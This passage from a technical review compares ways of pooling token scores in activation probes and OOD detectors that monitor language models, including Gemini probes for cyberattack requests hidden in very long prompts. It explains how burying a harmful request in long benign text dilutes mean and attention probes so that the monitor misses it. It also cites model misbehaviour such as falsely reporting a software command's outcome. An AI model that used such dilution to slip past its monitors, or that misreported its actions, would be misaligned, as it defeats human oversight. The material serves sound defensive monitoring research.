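On the CNN and Daily Mail articles, the AUROC was 66.83% with $\beta=0$, 97.76% with $\beta=0.25$ and 84.29% with $\beta=2$. Only $\beta$ changed between these runs, so the gain comes from the aggregation, and the best rule lies between the mean and the maximum. On the dialogues, every $\beta$ setting from 0.25 to 2 gave an AUROC above 99%.

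The researchers chose $\beta$ and the number of directions using a general collection of web text as stand-in OOD data, so the results don't show how well the detector works when tuned on in-distribution data alone. They also looked at which tokens received the most weight in OOD summaries and found it hard to trace the anomaly to one token or a small group. The advantage over the mean may therefore come from how tokens are distributed, not from a few strange words.

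Attention pooling helped much less with a translation model. It raised the average AUROC over eight OOD sets from 70.96% to 74.81%, but the detector still accepted 75% of OOD texts on average. On one set of news sentences, the AUROC was 56.44%. Better aggregation cannot help much if the hidden states barely differ or if the test texts are similar to the training data.

### When the last token works best

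Feng and colleagues compared three ways of pooling tokens in a detector that adds a Mahalanobis distance to a safety classifier's score. They tested the detector on seven kinds of misbehaviour absent from its training data, such as lying about a failed software command.

| Source of hidden states | Mean | Maximum | Last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original language model | 39.3 | 40.0 | 39.4 |
| Model fine-tuned as a safety classifier | 39.3 | 40.6 | 44.8 |

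*Average share of harmful conversations detected, in percent, when the detector flags 1% of safe ID conversations, from Feng and colleagues. The classifier alone detected 38.8%.*

They attribute the last token's advantage to its hidden state being the only one that can draw on the whole text, and to fine-tuning having trained the classifier to use that hidden state for its prediction. The first reason also applies to the original model, where the last token had no advantage, so fine-tuning probably matters more.

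The same experiments show how averaging can dilute a signal. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, averaged over its tokens. Adding it to the classifier raised detection of extreme flattery from 49.9% to 58.6%, because flattering words appear throughout the reply. Detection of false claims about software commands fell from 0.6% to 0.1%. In one such conversation, a user asks for a pizza and the model calls a mortgage calculator. Only a few tokens are surprising, so they have little effect on the average.

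*Unsupervised Layer-wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection* (2023) found that detection performance also varied widely between layers. *VI-OOD* (2024) found that intermediate layers of the 24-layer model RoBERTa-large outperformed the last layer with all four detectors tested. The latter paper suggests that intermediate layers keep information that OOD detection needs but ID classification does not.

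### How text length affects the mean and the maximum

A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on a model's activations to recognise some property. For the hidden state $x_j$ of each token it computes a score $w^\top x_j$, and a common version averages these scores over the text:

$$f_{\text{mean}}=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}w^\top x_j$$

Suppose benign tokens have independent scores with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a harmful text contains one token with a score of 10. The table shows what happens as the text grows.

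| Tokens | Contribution of the harmful token to the mean | Standard deviation of a benign text's mean | Typical maximum of a benign text | False alarms with a fixed threshold on the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.5 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 3.2 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 3.9 | 63% |

The harmful token moves the mean by one standard deviation in the 100-token text, but by only a tenth of a standard deviation in the 10,000-token text, which is practically undetectable. The maximum stays at 10 at any length, but longer benign texts have more chances to produce a high score. A threshold of 3.7 on the maximum gives false alarms on 1% of benign 100-token texts and 63% of benign 10,000-token texts. Raising the threshold to 5 would reduce the rate for 10,000 tokens to 0.3% and still catch the harmful token. The rise in benign maximums therefore matters most when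 developers set the threshold on short texts, or when harmful tokens score only slightly higher than the most extreme benign ones.

Averaging scores within short windows and then taking the highest average is a compromise between averaging over the whole text and taking the highest token score. Suppose the harmful part is a phrase of ten tokens that score about 2 on average. Their maximum is typically 3.5, which is lower than the maximum of a benign text with 10,000 tokens. But the average over a ten-token window containing the phrase is about 2, while the highest window average in the benign text is about 1.2.

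### The Gemini probes

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, faced this problem when building probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained the probes on short prompts and tested them on very long ones, because training on long prompts cost 22 times as much. They made the long attack prompts by placing a harmful request before, after or within a large body of code. The benign long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

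Several of their probes first pass each hidden state through a small neural network, which gives a vector $y_j$. An attention probe then computes a weighted average of token scores in each of $H$ heads and adds up the heads. Their MultiMax probe takes the highest score in each head instead:

$$f_{\text{attention}}=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\frac{\sum_j e^{q_h^\top y_j}\,v_h^\top y_j}{\sum_j e^{q_h^\top y_j}},\qquad f_{\text{MultiMax}}=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\max_j\,v_h^\top y_j$$

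Here $q_h$ determines the weights and $v_h$ determines the scores. A third design computes an attention-weighted average within each window of ten tokens and takes the highest average.

| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long benign prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 13.69 | 99.13 | 0.5 |
| Attention | 9.98 | 87.88 | 0.0 |
| Trained with attention, used with MultiMax | 8.35 | 0.0 | 43.97 |
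| MultiMax | 15.31 | 0.4 | 7.76 |
| MultiMax, 20 heads | 9.51 | 0.0 | 82.14 |
| Highest window average | 8.58 | 3.03 | 1.23 |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.40 | 1.34 | 1.17 |

*Error rates in percent, from Kramár and colleagues.*

The linear probe that averages scores over tokens catches most short attacks and almost no long ones. Attention helps surprisingly little, because its weights must sum to one and a long text still dilutes the weight on a harmful token. If that token's softmax exponent is 8 higher than every other token's, it gets 97% of the weight among 100 tokens, 23% among 10,000 and 0.3% among 900,000. Kramár and colleagues say the attention probe raises too many false alarms on long prompts, but in their results it raises none and misses most attacks.

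The second and third rows are the clearest test of aggregation because both probes were trained with attention. Switching to the maximum at inference removes all the misses on long attacks but creates false alarms on 44% of benign prompts. Training with the maximum reduces the false alarms, but using 20 heads increases them again. The score is the sum of each head's maximum, so the upward drift in each head probably adds up.

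A probe that uses ten-token windows performs nearly as well as the probe trained on long prompts, but takes a small fraction of the compute to train. Kramár and colleagues selected this design for further tests. It outperformed the ordinary attention probe in more than 99% of comparisons on resampled training runs. The same windowed probe with MultiMax had similar overall results, as did a design found by an automated search.

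These error rates depend on both the thresholds and the aggregation. The researchers set each threshold using only short prompts and weighted a false alarm on an ordinary request ten times as heavily as a missed attack. A threshold set on long prompts might reduce the errors of some MultiMax probes, but it could do little for the mean if the harmful request barely affects the score. The advantage of windows was also measured under this particular change in length. On public datasets where training and test texts came from the same distribution, ordinary attention probes performed very well.

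### Predicting whether an answer is correct

Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, reach a more favourable conclusion about averaging. Their probes predict whether a language model's answer is correct, and the researchers tested how well the probes transfer to unfamiliar questions. They discarded the answers with the lowest predicted reliability and measured how much the quality of the remaining answers improved, on a scale where 0 matches random ranking and 1 matches perfect ranking.

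In the main comparison of token rules, the probe was a small neural network on hidden states from the middle layer. The researchers trained it on the same kind of questions as in the test, on a mixture of other datasets, or only on datasets for a different task, such as summarising.

| Hidden states used | Same datasets | Different task | Average of both shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of answer tokens | 0.58 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
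| Last answer token | 0.57 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| Random answer token | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Last token before the answer | 0.46 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| Average of question and answer tokens | 0.33 | 0.06 | 0.07 |

*Average over two language models and three datasets, from Stacey and colleagues; higher is better.*

On familiar data, averaging the scores over tokens works as well as using the last token's score. A clear difference appears only with the larger shift, to a different task. After training on a mixture of other datasets, the last token scored about 0.31, as inferred from the reported averages, and the average over tokens scored 0.29. With a different task, the average over tokens did better by 0.16, about three times the typical variation between training runs. It also did better on every other language model tested.

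The last token must contain enough information about correctness, or scores based on it would do worse on familiar data too. A plausible explanation is that the way the last token represents this information depends on the task, while some of the information shared across tokens carries over to other tasks. Stacey and colleagues found that hidden states still contained information about correctness after a shift, but were related to correctness in a different way.

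Averaging makes the probe more robust, but not reliable. For short answers from Llama-3.1-8B, the probability the model assigned to its answer scored 0.57 and needed no training, while the middle-layer probe scored 0.35 after training on a different task. For long answers, most probes were close to chance after any shift.

### Localised and diffuse signals

The two studies' results are compatible because they compare different rules on different kinds of signal. Kramár and colleagues look for a short request in a very long prompt, so nearly all the tokens are irrelevant. Stacey and colleagues look only at the answer, where signs of an error may be spread over many tokens. Stacey and colleagues leave the maximum out of their comparison of token rules, and Kramár and colleagues do not report results for the last token.

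The earlier result reverses when the signal is spread across many tokens. Suppose an answer has 25 tokens with independent scores, and an error raises each score by half a standard deviation. The mean then has an AUROC of 96%, compared with about 77% for the maximum and 64% for a single token. The same trade-off between many small shifts and one large shift applies across channels.

Both studies also show that averaging over irrelevant tokens is harmful. When Stacey and colleagues included the question's tokens in the average, the score on familiar data fell from 0.58 to 0.33. The choice of tokens to average can matter as much as the choice between mean and maximum.

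A developer who does not know where in a text the signal will appear can test for both problems before using a probe. Inserting known harmful requests into longer and longer benign texts shows how quickly the score falls. Running the probe on benign texts of the same lengths shows how much the score rises with length, and lets the developer set a separate threshold for each range of lengths.
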